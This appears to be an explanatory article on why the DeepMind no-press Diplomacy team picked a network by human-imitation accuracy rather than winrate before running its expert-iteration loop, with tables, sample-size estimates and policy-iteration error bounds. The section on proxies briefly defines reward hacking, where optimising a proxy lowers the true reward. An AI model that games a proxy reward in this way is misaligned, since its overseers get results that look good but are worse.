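# Choosing a model by imitation accuracy rather than winrate when reinforcement learning builds on imitation

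## What are imitation accuracy, winrate and an improvement loop?

A team that trains a program to play a board game can end up with two neural networks, one that predicts human moves more accurately and one that wins more games. Only one can start the next stage of training, so the team has to choose by either imitation accuracy, the share of human moves a network predicts correctly, or winrate, its average score in the games it plays.

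*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes work at the AI company DeepMind, where the team faced this decision and chose the model that predicted better. Diplomacy is a game for seven players, each controlling a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, each player writes one order for each of their units: hold, move, support another unit, or convoy an army across water. All players reveal their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they may not talk to each other. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) puts the average at 26 possible orders per unit. The DeepMind team estimated that the seven players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders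 per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess.

### Learning from examples and learning from results

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A Diplomacy policy might give 70% to moving France's army from Paris into Burgundy, 20% to leaving it in Paris and 10% to everything else. To play, a program can take the most probable action or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Close to zero, the program almost always picks the most probable action, and higher values spread its choices out. Some randomness helps in Diplomacy because opponents can exploit a player whose orders they can predict.

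A value function estimates the result a player can expect from a given position. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines it as the expected return from starting in that position and following a particular policy, so the same position can have a higher value for a strong player than for a weak one. In Hex, for example, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. One player always wins, so the value of a position is the probability of winning from it.

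*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes two common ways to train a policy by whether the human expert supplies demonstrations of the task or rewards for good behaviour. Imitation learning uses demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict the moves people made (the labels) from the positions in recorded games (the inputs).

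Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average cross-entropy loss. For a single position s, the loss is −log π(a*|s), where π(a*|s) is the probability the network gives to the expert's move a*. If a Hex network gave that move a probability of 60%, the loss would be about 0.51 (with natural logarithms), and at 1% it would be about 4.6. The value function learns from game results in much the same way. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) trains a value function for Hex with the loss −z log V(s) − (1 − z) log(1 − V(s)), where z is 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat. If the value function estimates an 80% chance of winning, the loss is 0.22 if the player goes on to win and 1.61 if not.

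Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead. The program plays, receives a reward (in a board game, often nothing until the end and then 1 for a win), and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. Nobody tells it which move was right, so it isn't limited by its teachers' skill, but a single result after dozens of turns gives little information about any one turn. Starting from an imitation-trained network helps because the program already plays sensible moves when reinforcement learning begins.

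### Scoring an imitator

A network can memorise the games it trained on, so researchers measure its accuracy only on games held out of training. The DeepMind team held out 2,000 randomly selected games from each of two collections, one with negotiation between players and one without. Paquette and colleagues held out the last 5% of their games, ordered by identification number. Researchers also choose whose moves the network should imitate. When training its policy, the DeepMind team left out powers that finished with fewer than seven supply centres. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Gray, Lerer and colleagues kept only players with above-average ratings. They warned that accuracies from before and after a change of data are not comparable, so an accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing which data were used.

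The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, which is how often the network's most probable move is the one the person made. A network that puts 45% on the human move and 46% on another scores zero on that position, the same as a network that gives the human move almost no probability. Cross-entropy distinguishes these cases, so two networks with equal top-1 accuracy can have quite different losses.

In Hex or chess a turn is one move, so a prediction is correct if it matches that move. A Diplomacy turn is a set of orders, which the network produces one unit at a time, each order depending on those before it. One can then measure accuracy per unit with teacher forcing, which means that before each prediction the network is given the orders the person gave to the earlier units, even if it would have chosen others. The term comes from training. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), about agents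 that follow written directions through real environments, contrasts it with "student-forcing", in which the agent's own sampled actions become the context for its next ones. Teacher forcing is also used to test models outside games. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with video and sound, replaces a model's earlier answers with correct ones so that earlier mistakes do not affect the current answer.

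Whole-turn accuracy is the stricter measure, counting a prediction as correct only if every order matches. It is much lower than per-order accuracy, mostly because the probabilities of getting each order right multiply. If a player has five units and the network predicts each order correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Real orders are not independent, though. If Marseille supports the move from Paris to Burgundy, Paris is very probably moving to Burgundy. Some turns are also easier to predict than others. If half of all turns are routine, with 90% accuracy on each order, and half are hard to predict, with 30%, the average per order is still 60%. But whole-turn accuracy on five orders is now about 30%, nearly all of it from the routine half.

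A single model's imitation accuracy can vary widely depending on how it is measured. DipNet, the imitation network of Paquette and colleagues, predicted 61.3% of unit orders with teacher forcing, but only 47.5% when it had to build on its own earlier choices, since one departure from the human plan tends to lead to others. It got the whole turn right 23.5% of the time. That is roughly what three independent orders at 61.3% would give, although players begin with three or four units and often control more. Turns with only one or two orders explain part of this difference, and correlation between orders probably explains much of the rest. The whole-turn figure was the same with and without teacher forcing, because the network receives the same information either way as long as every order so far matches the human's.

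### Winrate and its opponents

In a two-player game without draws, winrate is the share of games won. Diplomacy also needs a scoring rule, because many games end in a draw. In its evaluations, the DeepMind team gave 1 for a win, 1/n to each of n players still alive when a game ran out of time, and 0 otherwise. Gray and colleagues describe another common system, sum-of-squares scoring, which divides the square of a player's supply centre count by the sum of all players' squares. If three survivors draw with 17, 10 and 7 centres, an equal split gives each of them 33%, while sum-of-squares gives them 66%, 23% and 11%. So "winrate" in this literature usually means an average score, and two papers can use the word for different quantities.

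The standard test is the 1v6 match, in which one copy of the agent under test plays against six copies of another agent. If all seven are identical, each can expect a seventh of the total score, so parity is about 14.3%. A score of 20% is good. Parity holds only as an average over the seven countries, because some countries are stronger than others. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won outright 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%. Researchers also run the reverse match, with six copies of the tested agent against one opponent. The average score per copy then cannot exceed a sixth, or 16.7%, which the six reach if the opponent never scores.

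Unlike accuracy on a fixed set of games, winrate depends on the opponents. DORA, the agent in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), learned without any human games. It scored about 11% against six copies of SearchBot, the agent of Gray and colleagues, which adds search to a network trained on human play. Yet other agents could not compete when all their opponents were copies of DORA. Temperature also affects winrate, and Gray and colleagues reported scores for their imitation networks at two settings. Winrates are also noisy. After 116 games against people on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot's average score still had a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

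### The loop

An improvement operator turns a policy into a stronger but slower player. Anthony, Tian and Barber's operator for Hex was a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with the network guiding the simulations towards plausible moves. Such a search is infeasible in Diplomacy, so the DeepMind team used sampling instead. During training, their operator drew 16 candidate turns for a player from a policy network and two samples of what the opponents might do, computed the position each combination would produce, and kept the candidate with the highest average value.

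An improvement loop alternates between applying such an operator and teaching a network to imitate the result. In outline:

```
policy, value = imitate(human games)

repeat for each round:
    player = improve(policy, value)    # slower, stronger
    games  = let player play all sides
    policy = train to predict the moves in games
    value  = train to predict the results of games
```

In the first line, the network imitates people. Inside the loop, it imitates the improved player instead, which builds the gain from search into a network that can choose a move immediately. The next round applies the operator to that better network. Anthony, Tian and Barber called their version expert iteration, with the search as the "expert" and the network as the "apprentice", and said that the speed of learning depends partly on how closely the apprentice matches the expert. Human games are optional.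 Their final Hex player started from scratch, whereas the Diplomacy loop began with human imitation to get a stronger start.

Not all reinforcement learning after imitation has this form. Paquette and colleagues loaded DipNet's weights into a second agent and adjusted them directly using rewards from self-play, with no search and no second teacher to copy. Both set-ups start from the imitation-trained network but use its weights differently.

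### Architecture, starting weights or final checkpoint

"Which network should we pick?" can refer to three decisions, and the case for imitation accuracy differs between them.

A team may be choosing an architecture, meaning how the network encodes the board and turns that encoding into orders. The architecture stays the same for the whole run, but the loop will overwrite the weights. In the basic form of expert iteration, each round restarts imitation from scratch, so the old weights are discarded entirely. Any flaw in how the first network plays can then survive only through the games it helped to produce.

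The team may instead have settled on a layout and be choosing starting weights from several trained versions of it, perhaps trained on different data or for different lengths of time. This choice has more lasting effects when later training adjusts the weights than when it replaces them. The DeepMind team described its decision as one about architecture, but the human-imitation network with the chosen layout also started the loop and, in the main runs, supplied half of the candidate moves in every round.

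The remaining decision is which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from some moment in training) to deploy or report at the end. No further training will fix its faults, so what matters is how well it plays. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues used winrate to make this choice for a conventional reinforcement-learning run that served as a comparison. They reported the checkpoint that scored best against the imitation network the run had started from.

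### Proxies

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one they want. It needs some connection to the real goal, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define this connection precisely for rewards. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur when a chosen base policy acts. In their traffic control example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commuting times because, in ordinary human driving, higher speeds tend to accompany shorter commutes. The definition doesn't limit how far the two can diverge in situations that ordinary driving rarely or never produces. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leads to a policy with less true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated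 Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition, but with the term "reference policy" instead of "base policy".

The same idea applies to choosing between networks, although the correlation that matters there is across candidate networks rather than across moves. The team wants a strong player after the loop has finished. Imitation accuracy on human games and the network's winrate before the loop are both proxies for that, even though winrate looks much more like the goal. To measure the goal itself, the team would have to run the whole loop for every candidate.

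## Why did the Diplomacy researchers pick the network that won fewer games?

Anthony and colleagues compared four architectures but ran the full loop only with the one that predicted human orders most accurately. Against six copies of DipNet, it scored 13.3%, a little below parity, while the second most accurate architecture scored 17.7%. They explained in an appendix that they chose it partly because of how the loop works and partly because of an odd habit the network had learned from human players.

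### The human games and DipNet

All four architectures are based on DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues trained on a collection of 156,468 human games. Of these, 33,279 were no-press games and 105,266 were "press" games, which allowed private negotiation, but the collection leaves out the messages.

DipNet has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the board into a set of numbers for each province and repeatedly mixes in information from neighbouring provinces. The decoder writes the player's orders one at a time, working across the map so that neighbouring units come close together in the sequence. The encoder also receives a hand-designed summary of the last round of movement orders, meant to show who is friendly with whom. If Marseille supported Paris into Burgundy, the summary records the type of unit in Marseille, its owner, the type of order, the owner of the army in Paris, and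 who occupies or owns Burgundy. This history helps prediction because players in no-press games can signal to each other only through their orders. Without it, accuracy per order fell from 61.3% to 60.3%.

DipNet was much stronger than earlier programs. One DipNet playing against six copies of Albert, the best rule-based program, won 28.9% of games outright, while one Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8%. But the reinforcement learning that Paquette and colleagues added did not significantly improve DipNet's score on a standard skill rating (28.1 before, 27.4 after).

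The DeepMind team reused the same collection. They removed games with unusual maps or rules and games their software could not replay, which left 96,252 press games and 20,023 no-press games for training. They trained the networks on an equal mixture of the two.

### How the operator chooses a turn

The team called their improvement operator Sampled Best Response. A best response is the policy that would score highest against given opponents if they went on playing the same way. Nobody can compute one exactly in Diplomacy, so the operator only looks for a better choice on the current turn. For one player in one position, it works as follows:

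1. Draw two sets of orders for the opponents from a policy network. The team called these base profiles.
2. Draw 16 candidate turns for the player.
3. Combine each candidate with each profile and apply the rules of the game, which involve no chance. This gives 32 possible next positions.
4. Use the value network to estimate the player's final result from each position.
5. Average the two estimates for each candidate and play the candidate with the highest average.

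In symbols, the score of a candidate c in position s is

Q(c) = ½ [V(T(s, c, b₁)) + V(T(s, c, b₂))],

where b₁ and b₂ are the two profiles, T gives the position that follows from a set of orders, and V is the value network's estimate.

Suppose France wants Burgundy. If two units of equal strength try to enter a province, neither gets in, but support from another unit adds one to a unit's strength. One candidate sends Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseille. Another sends Paris to Burgundy alone and uses Marseille to take Spain. In the first profile of opponents' orders, the German army in Munich stays put and both attacks on Burgundy succeed. The value network gives 0.18 for the supported attack and 0.24 for the unsupported one. In the second profile, Munich also moves to Burgundy. The supported attack still succeeds and is worth 0.17, but the unsupported one fails and is worth 0.08.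 The supported attack averages 0.175 and the unsupported one 0.16, so the operator plays the supported attack. The team tested all candidates against the same two profiles so that the choice would not depend on which candidate drew the easier opponents.

In the first round, the imitation network proposes candidate turns and predicts the opponents' turns. The operator can only choose among the candidates, so its success also depends on whether they include good turns.

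With so few samples, the operator may choose a different turn each time it is applied to the same position. This variation is useful because an exact best response usually plays the same turn every time, which opponents can exploit. The team tested this in Colonel Blotto, a small game in which players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. Repeated exact best responses made no progress, while repeated sampled ones came much closer to a stable solution.

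The team built three versions of the loop around the operator. In iterated best response (IBR), each round computes a response to the latest policy. The other two approximate fictitious play, a game theory method in which players respond to the average of their opponents' play so far. FPPI-1 trains the network to imitate the average of the responses from all rounds. FPPI-2 trains it to imitate only the newest response, but takes the opponents' orders from a randomly chosen earlier checkpoint.

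### Four architectures compared

The team started with its own replication of DipNet and made three cumulative changes. The figures below are percentages, and accuracy per order is measured with teacher forcing.

| Architecture | Per order, no-press | Whole turn, no-press | Per order, press | Whole turn, press | 1v6 against DipNet | 6v1 against DipNet | 1v6 against random | 6v1 against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
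| DipNet replication | 58.03 | 26.86 | 56.35 | 25.67 | 15.99 | 14.42 | 100 | 16.67 |
| + encoder changes | 60.32 | 30.28 | 59.08 | 30.79 | 16.75 | 14.51 | 100 | 16.66 |
| + relational decoder | 61.97 | 30.73 | 60.08 | 30.26 | 17.71 | 14.33 | 100 | 16.67 |
| − alliance features | 62.46 | 31.36 | 60.68 | 30.96 | 13.30 | 14.25 | 99.16 | 16.66 |

The replication predicted 58.03% of no-press orders and scored slightly above parity against the original DipNet.

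For the second row, the team simplified the encoder by removing a component that adjusted its calculations to the player's country and the season, and let each province keep its own features alongside those of its neighbours. These changes brought the largest gain in accuracy, 2.3 points per no-press order and 3.4 points per whole turn, but the 1v6 score rose by less than a point.

The third row adds a new decoder, which places the orders chosen so far on the map and passes information between neighbouring provinces before it chooses the next one. Accuracy per order rose again and the 1v6 score reached its highest value, 17.71%, although whole-turn accuracy on press games fell by half a point.

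For the last row, the team replaced DipNet's hand-designed summary (the "alliance features") with the whole board from the last movement phase and a learned representation of every order since. All four accuracy figures rose, and no-press accuracy per order went from 61.97% to 62.46%. But the 1v6 score fell by a quarter, to 13.30%, and the network no longer beat six random players every time.

The 6v1 columns hardly change. They give the average score per copy, which cannot exceed 16.67%, and the lone opponent gets the rest of the total score. Six copies of the last architecture averaged 14.25%, so the DipNet playing against them scored 100 − 6 × 14.25 = 14.5%. Against six copies of the third architecture, DipNet scored 14.0%. By this measure, the two architectures are almost equally strong, and both are close to DipNet in strength.

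### Could the gap be chance?

Anthony and colleagues gave no confidence interval for these winrates and did not report how many games they played. One can still work out how many games it would take to detect a gap of this size. If each score is treated as a plain win or loss, the number of games per network for an 80% chance of finding the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

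With p₁ = 0.1771 and p₂ = 0.1330, this gives about 1,050 games. Draws make scores less variable than wins and losses alone, so somewhat fewer would be enough. For their main results, the team reported winrates accurate to within half a point, which takes many more games. If they played a similar number here, chance in the games cannot explain the fall.

The rises in the earlier rows are much harder to detect. By the same formula, detecting the rise from 15.99% to 16.75% takes about 37,000 games per network, and detecting the rise from 16.75% to 17.71% takes about 24,000. So the table is fairly good evidence that the last change hurt play against DipNet, but much weaker evidence that the first two helped.

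Chance also affects training, since two networks with the same architecture can turn out differently if they start from different random weights. The team pointed out that the intervals in their winrate tables don't include this variation, and they mentioned no repeated training runs for the four architectures. Trained again, the third architecture might have scored 15% or 19%.

A separate set of matches confirms that the chosen network was weaker than DipNet. In the team's main results, it scored 12.6% against six DipNets, and a lone DipNet scored 16.3% against six copies of it. Both figures are accurate to within half a point. The team did not include the rejected architecture in those matches.

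### The team's reasons

The first reason was that the loop relies on imitation, so "imitation performance is the chief desideratum". An architecture that fits human moves well may also fit the operator's moves well, in which case the first network's winrate matters less. But the team reported accuracy only on human moves, so they assumed the ranking of architectures would carry over to the operator's moves.

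The second reason was that a habit learned from abandoned games had distorted the winrates. The team found that their most accurate network scored 99.16% against random players instead of 100% because in some games it ordered all its units to hold, turn after turn, until the game reached a 50-year limit. When people abandon online games, the records show their units holding for the rest of the game, and a network that predicts human orders well has to predict this too. If a player's units all held last turn, the best guess is often that they will all hold again. When the network plays, its own orders become the history it sees on the next turn, so one idle turn can lead to a long series of them.

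The team suggested that the new encoder reproduced this behaviour better because its input includes the previous board and all the orders since. That is plausible, though DipNet's older summary also recorded the type of each order, so a run of holds was already visible. The training data should also have contained fewer abandoned positions than the full collection, because the team left out players who finished with fewer than seven supply centres, and idle players tend to lose centres. The remaining cases were presumably people who left while they were doing well.

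The network's habit of holding all its units may account for only part of its fall in winrate. Against random players, the habit was rare. A game that times out with all seven players alive gives the network 14.3% instead of 100%, and one with two survivors gives it 50%, so a loss of 0.84 points means that between 1% and 2% of games stalled. Against DipNet, about a quarter of games would have had to stall to lower the score from 17.71% to 13.30%, even if every stalled game scored nothing. This could have happened, because games against DipNet are harder to win and probably last longer, which gives the habit more chances to start. But if the network held all its units mainly in losing positions, it lost few points by doing so. The team did not report how often the network held all its units against DipNet.

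Results from another team, Gray and colleagues, suggest that the new input does not by itself make a network weak. They adopted the same encoder changes, including the previous board and the orders since. Before they switched to a smaller, more select set of games, their network scored 19.8% against six DipNets at a temperature of 0.1 and 15.0% at 0.5. They also used a different decoder, a different scoring rule and more protection against memorising the training games, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

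### Does the operator correct the habit?

Anthony and colleagues wrote that the problem was "easily addressed by the improvement operator". When the network proposes holding everything, the operator can pick another candidate that the value network rates higher, provided the sample contains one. If the network gives 95% probability to holding everything, 16 independent draws contain at least one alternative 56% of the time. One active turn may be enough to end the series, though, because it changes the history the network receives on the next turn.

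The operator also needs a value network that rates the better turn higher, and the team's results on this are discouraging. In another appendix, they applied the operator to the human-imitation network without further training. They used more compute than in the loop, with 64 candidates at each of four temperatures. This player scored only 12.5% against six DipNets, about the same as the imitation network without the operator. Against six copies of the imitation network, it scored 15.8%, slightly above parity.

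The operator did much worse in the reverse match. When six players used it and one used the plain imitation network, the plain network scored 28.1%, about twice its fair share. A lone DipNet scored 38.6% against the same six. Although the operator was supposed to improve the network, six players using it were easier to beat than six plain imitation networks.

The team blamed the value network, which had learned from the results of human games and might be inaccurate for games between networks. There is good reason to believe this, because 60% of the human games ended in a draw, often because players agreed to one or joined forces to stop a leader. The team's agents were unable to agree a draw, so a position that is safe for a person may be lost for a network. The error probably grows when all seven players stray from human play, which would explain why six copies did so much worse than one.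 The team ran into the same weakness when they searched for ways to exploit the imitation network. Its value function led to weak exploits, so they used a value function from a finished loop instead.

Gray and colleagues got far better results with a similar operator. Their program, BRBot, also picks the best reply to the moves that a human-imitation network predicts, and it scored 67.3% against six DipNets. Before using its value network, BRBot played each option forward for a few more turns, with the imitation network choosing everyone's orders. It also considered the moves that the network rated most probable instead of random draws. Human imitation can therefore support a large improvement in one step if the operator evaluates the results well enough.

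So the claim that the operator easily corrects the habit is doubtful for the first round of the loop, when the value network still reflects human games. It is more convincing for later rounds, when the value network has learned from games the loop produced. The team did not measure how often the network held all its units in any round.

### How the full loop performed

The loop worked despite this poor first step. The table gives average percentage scores in 1v6 matches. "Chosen network" means the imitation network with the most accurate architecture. The scores for the three loop versions are averages over five training runs.

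| Player | Alone against six DipNets | One DipNet against six copies | Alone against six chosen networks | One chosen network against six copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen network | 12.6 | 16.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Chosen network with operator | 12.5 | 38.6 | 15.8 | 28.1 |
| Policy gradient | 14.1 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| IBR | 20.7 | 1.8 | 25.8 | 1.9 |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 25.9 | 3.0 |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 1.1 |

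All three versions of the loop ended far stronger than the network they began with. A lone copy of that network scored at most 3% against six copies of any of the final agents. Scores against DipNet rose quickly and then levelled off, but the agents kept improving against a mixed group of finished agents from different versions of the loop. Within a single run, nearly every checkpoint the team tested beat all the earlier ones.

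Beating DipNet is weaker evidence of general strength than it looks, because the loop starts by computing replies to a network trained on the same human games. In the public reviews of the paper by Anthony and colleagues, one of the four reviewers compared this to rock-paper-scissors. If DipNet plays rock too often, a program can learn to beat it by playing paper without being stronger in general. The reviewer asked for games against Albert, which had no connection to the human data, and found the results convincing. None of the four questioned choosing the architecture by imitation accuracy.

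The policy-gradient row gives the results of another method that started from the chosen network. Anthony and colleagues adjusted the network's weights directly, making orders more probable when they led to better results than expected, with no operator and no imitation. Its score against the original network rose for about three million steps of play and then declined. The best checkpoint scored only 18.7% against six copies of the original network and 14.1% against six DipNets. Against six copies of any finished loop agent, it scored less than 3%.

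The chosen network was therefore not good enough to make every kind of further training succeed. The gains depended on the loop, where accurate imitation has a specific role. This result is consistent with the team's argument but doesn't test it, because the policy-gradient run and the loop differ in much more than their use of imitation.

The team never ran the loop from the rejected architecture, which would have tested their choice directly. They tried 15 variants of the loop with the chosen architecture, changing where the candidates, the opponents' orders and the value estimates came from. The final scores against six DipNets ranged from 13.2% to 27.3%, and the three lowest came from variants that drew candidates only from the latest network and not from the original human imitator. Because settings inside the loop changed the final score by up to 14 points, the rejected architecture's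 initial 4.4-point lead in winrate and the chosen one's half-point lead in accuracy are both weak evidence of which would have finished ahead.

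## Why would better imitation make the loop improve faster?

Three years before the Diplomacy work, its first author, Anthony, wrote the Hex paper with Tian and Barber. They named two factors that determine how fast such a loop improves: how much stronger the search is than the network it starts from, and how much of that extra strength the next network acquires by imitating the search. The search's advantage limits how far the network can improve in one round, and the quality of imitation determines how close it gets to that limit. The network's winrate before the loop starts is not one of the two factors.

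### How expert iteration collects its examples

In expert iteration, the current network plays itself to generate positions, and the search supplies the moves to imitate. This resembles DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an imitation-learning method in which the learner plays, an expert supplies the right move for each position the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples so far. The learner therefore practises on the kinds of position it will meet in play. One version of expert iteration also keeps the examples from earlier rounds, and would be DAgger if its search never improved.

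Anthony, Tian and Barber first tested the imitation step alone, with a search that used no network. After training a network on 100,000 examples, they added three more batches of 100,000 from positions the network had reached, which raised its rating by 120 Elo. Some of that gain may come from having more data. (In a two-player game, a lead of 100 Elo means an expected score of 64%, and 40 Elo means 56%.) The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so it had essentially matched the search's strength.

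Good imitation also strengthened the next search. With this network as a guide, the search won 97% of games against the unguided version, a lead of about 600 Elo. Running the network halved the search's speed, but the effect of that was small in comparison, since the unguided search scored only 56% against the original when given twice as many simulations.

The network guides the search by adding a bonus to each move's score when the search selects the next move to examine. The bonus is 100 × π(a|s)/(n + 1), where π(a|s) is the probability the network gives the move and n is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 30% gets a bonus of 30 before its first trial and 0.3 after 99 trials. The score also includes the average result of the simulated games, which lies between 0 and 1. The network's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search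 tries first, but the results can later outweigh them.

### When a weaker network overtakes

A network that loses more games at the start can end up ahead if it imitates better. As a hypothetical example, suppose the operator adds 100 Elo each round. Network A starts 40 Elo ahead of network B, but A recovers 60% of each gain and B recovers 65%. A improves by 60 Elo a round and B by 65, so B catches up after 40/5 = 8 rounds and leads by 60 Elo after 20.

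The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes only what it states.

| Change to the example | B draws level | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 8 rounds | B gains 5 Elo a round on A |
| Both recover 60% | Never | A stays 40 ahead |
| B recovers 60.5% | After 80 rounds | B gains 0.5 a round on A |
| The operator's gain shrinks by 10% a round | In round 16 | B ends 10 ahead |
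| The operator's gain shrinks by 20% a round | Never | A ends 15 ahead |
| B's rounds take 10% longer | Never | A's lead slowly grows |
| Gains shrink near a ceiling, and imitation loses a fixed amount | In round 6 | B ends 50 ahead |

In the last row, the operator closes a tenth of the distance to a ceiling 1,000 Elo above B's starting strength. In each round, A loses a fixed 40 Elo through imperfect imitation and B loses 35, rather than a percentage. Each network stops improving when the operator's gain equals this loss, which happens 400 Elo below the ceiling for A and 350 below it for B. B therefore ends up stronger because it imitates better, and A's early lead has no lasting effect.

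The case for B is even stronger if its 40 Elo deficit comes from a fault that the operator removes. The deficit then disappears in the first round, and B leads from then on. This argument combines the two reasons the Diplomacy team gave, that the loop relies on imitation and that the operator would correct the habit of holding every unit.

The gain from search does shrink in real training. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) trained a Hex player with a search that adjusts part of the network during play instead of building a tree. The search was 466 Elo stronger than the network alone near the start of training, 198 halfway through and 166 at the end. With tree search added to the same three networks, the gains were 481, 244 and 171. So the network was still much weaker than the search after imitating it for a long time, as in the last row of the table, but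 it was still improving and had not reached a final level.

In the same experiments, a simpler search was on average about 65 Elo weaker than policy gradient search when both used the same network. But after a full training run with each, the player trained with policy gradient search finished 55 Elo above MoHex 2.0, a strong Hex program, and the one trained with the simpler search finished 280 below it. This is evidence that the advantage of a better operator adds up over many rounds. The experiments did not vary how well the network imitated the operator, so the claim that better imitation has the same effect is an inference.

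### Error bounds for policy iteration

Expert iteration is a form of approximate policy iteration, an older method with a well-developed theory. Exact policy iteration computes the value of the current policy in every state, switches to the best action in each state according to those values, and repeats. It reaches an optimal policy if the problem has finitely many policies. Approximate policy iteration allows errors in both steps. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) described AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and other games, as a straightforward implementation of approximate policy iteration.

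In a 1996 book, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave a limit on the damage such errors can do. A chapter of Bertsekas's later textbook on dynamic programming, *Contractive Models*, contains a short proof. In the notation used here, the result is

limsup (k→∞) maxₛ [V\*(s) − V^πₖ(s)] ≤ (δ + 2γε) / (1 − γ)².

- πₖ is the policy after k rounds, V^πₖ(s) is its true value from state s, and V\*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve there. The left side is the largest shortfall in any state after many rounds.
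- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size, so rewards matter over a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.
- ε is the value error, the most by which the value estimate is wrong in any state.
- δ is the policy-improvement error. It is the most by which the new policy's choice falls short of the best action in any state, judged one step ahead with the estimated values.

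(The textbook has α for γ and uses δ and ε the other way round.)

Imitation error belongs in δ because the policy at the end of a round is the network rather than the operator it imitates. Suppose the best move in a position is worth 0.62, the operator finds one worth 0.60, and the network plays one worth 0.55. The network's move is worth 0.07 less than the best move, with 0.02 of the gap due to the operator and 0.05 due to imperfect imitation.

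The proof follows the error through one round. If eₖ is the largest shortfall after round k, then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ γeₖ + (δ + 2γε)/(1 − γ).

The value error counts twice because the estimate can be too high after the chosen action and too low after the best one. The policy can make these mistakes at every step, so they add up over the horizon, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − γ). Each round builds on the policy from the previous round, so errors also add up over rounds, which gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

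After k rounds, the starting policy's shortfall e₀ contributes only γᵏe₀, which shrinks towards zero, while every round adds new imitation error. This supports choosing the model by imitation accuracy rather than initial strength. The Diplomacy loop fits this result less closely, because the first network kept supplying half of the candidate moves.

The bound is almost useless as a guarantee for a long game. If values lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and both errors are only 0.01, the bound is 0.0298/0.0001 = 298, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, δ + 2γε would have to be at most 0.00001. If the policies settle down instead of cycling, the denominator is 1 − γ, but the bound is still about 3.

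In *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023) note that the bound cannot be improved in general, yet the method usually performs much better in practice. They prove a different bound, for the average reward per step, that does not grow with the horizon. Its denominator is a lower limit on the share of time any policy spends in any state. In a game with an enormous number of positions, that limit is tiny, so this bound is no more useful than the first.

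Bertsekas also observed that a few rounds often bring most of the improvement. This is an advantage of the method, but it may leave network B too few useful rounds to catch up.

### Why the bound does not cover Diplomacy

The theorem applies to one decision-maker in an unchanging environment, where V\* is a fixed target. A Diplomacy player's results also depend on six other players. If their policies were fixed, the theorem would apply to the remaining player, but the loop changes all seven policies every round. A policy can therefore improve against last round's opponents and get worse against others.

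This can go wrong, as in Colonel Blotto, where repeated exact best responses made no progress. With three fields, any fixed division (x, y, z) with at least two coins in the last field loses to (x + 1, y + 1, z − 2), which wins two of the three fields. So each best response that Anthony, Eccles and colleagues computed was as exploitable as the one before, even with no imitation error.

They did prove that, in games with many players, an idealised, continuous-time form of fictitious play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain on average by committing to a single fixed action instead. A player following such an equilibrium may still be weak against new opponents. So for Diplomacy, the policy-iteration bound explains why imitation error could matter, but it cannot predict which of two networks will end up stronger.

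### Policy improvement as classification

Some versions of policy iteration make the link to prediction accuracy explicit. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) describes a method by Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr that treats states as examples and actions as class labels. From each sampled state, the program tries every action and simulates what follows if the current policy makes all later choices. The action with the best results becomes the state's label, and a new classifier trained to predict these labels becomes the next policy. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) points out that this makes it possible to express reinforcement learning performance in terms of classifier performance.

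The relevant measure of performance isn't plain accuracy, though. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) defines the loss in one round as

L = E[g(s) × 1{π(s) ≠ a\*(s)}],

where the average is over the training states, a\*(s) is the best action given the current policy's values, and the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the new policy π chooses something else and 0 otherwise. The weight g(s) is the action gap, the value lost by choosing wrongly. The analysis then traces how the losses from all rounds affect the final policy.

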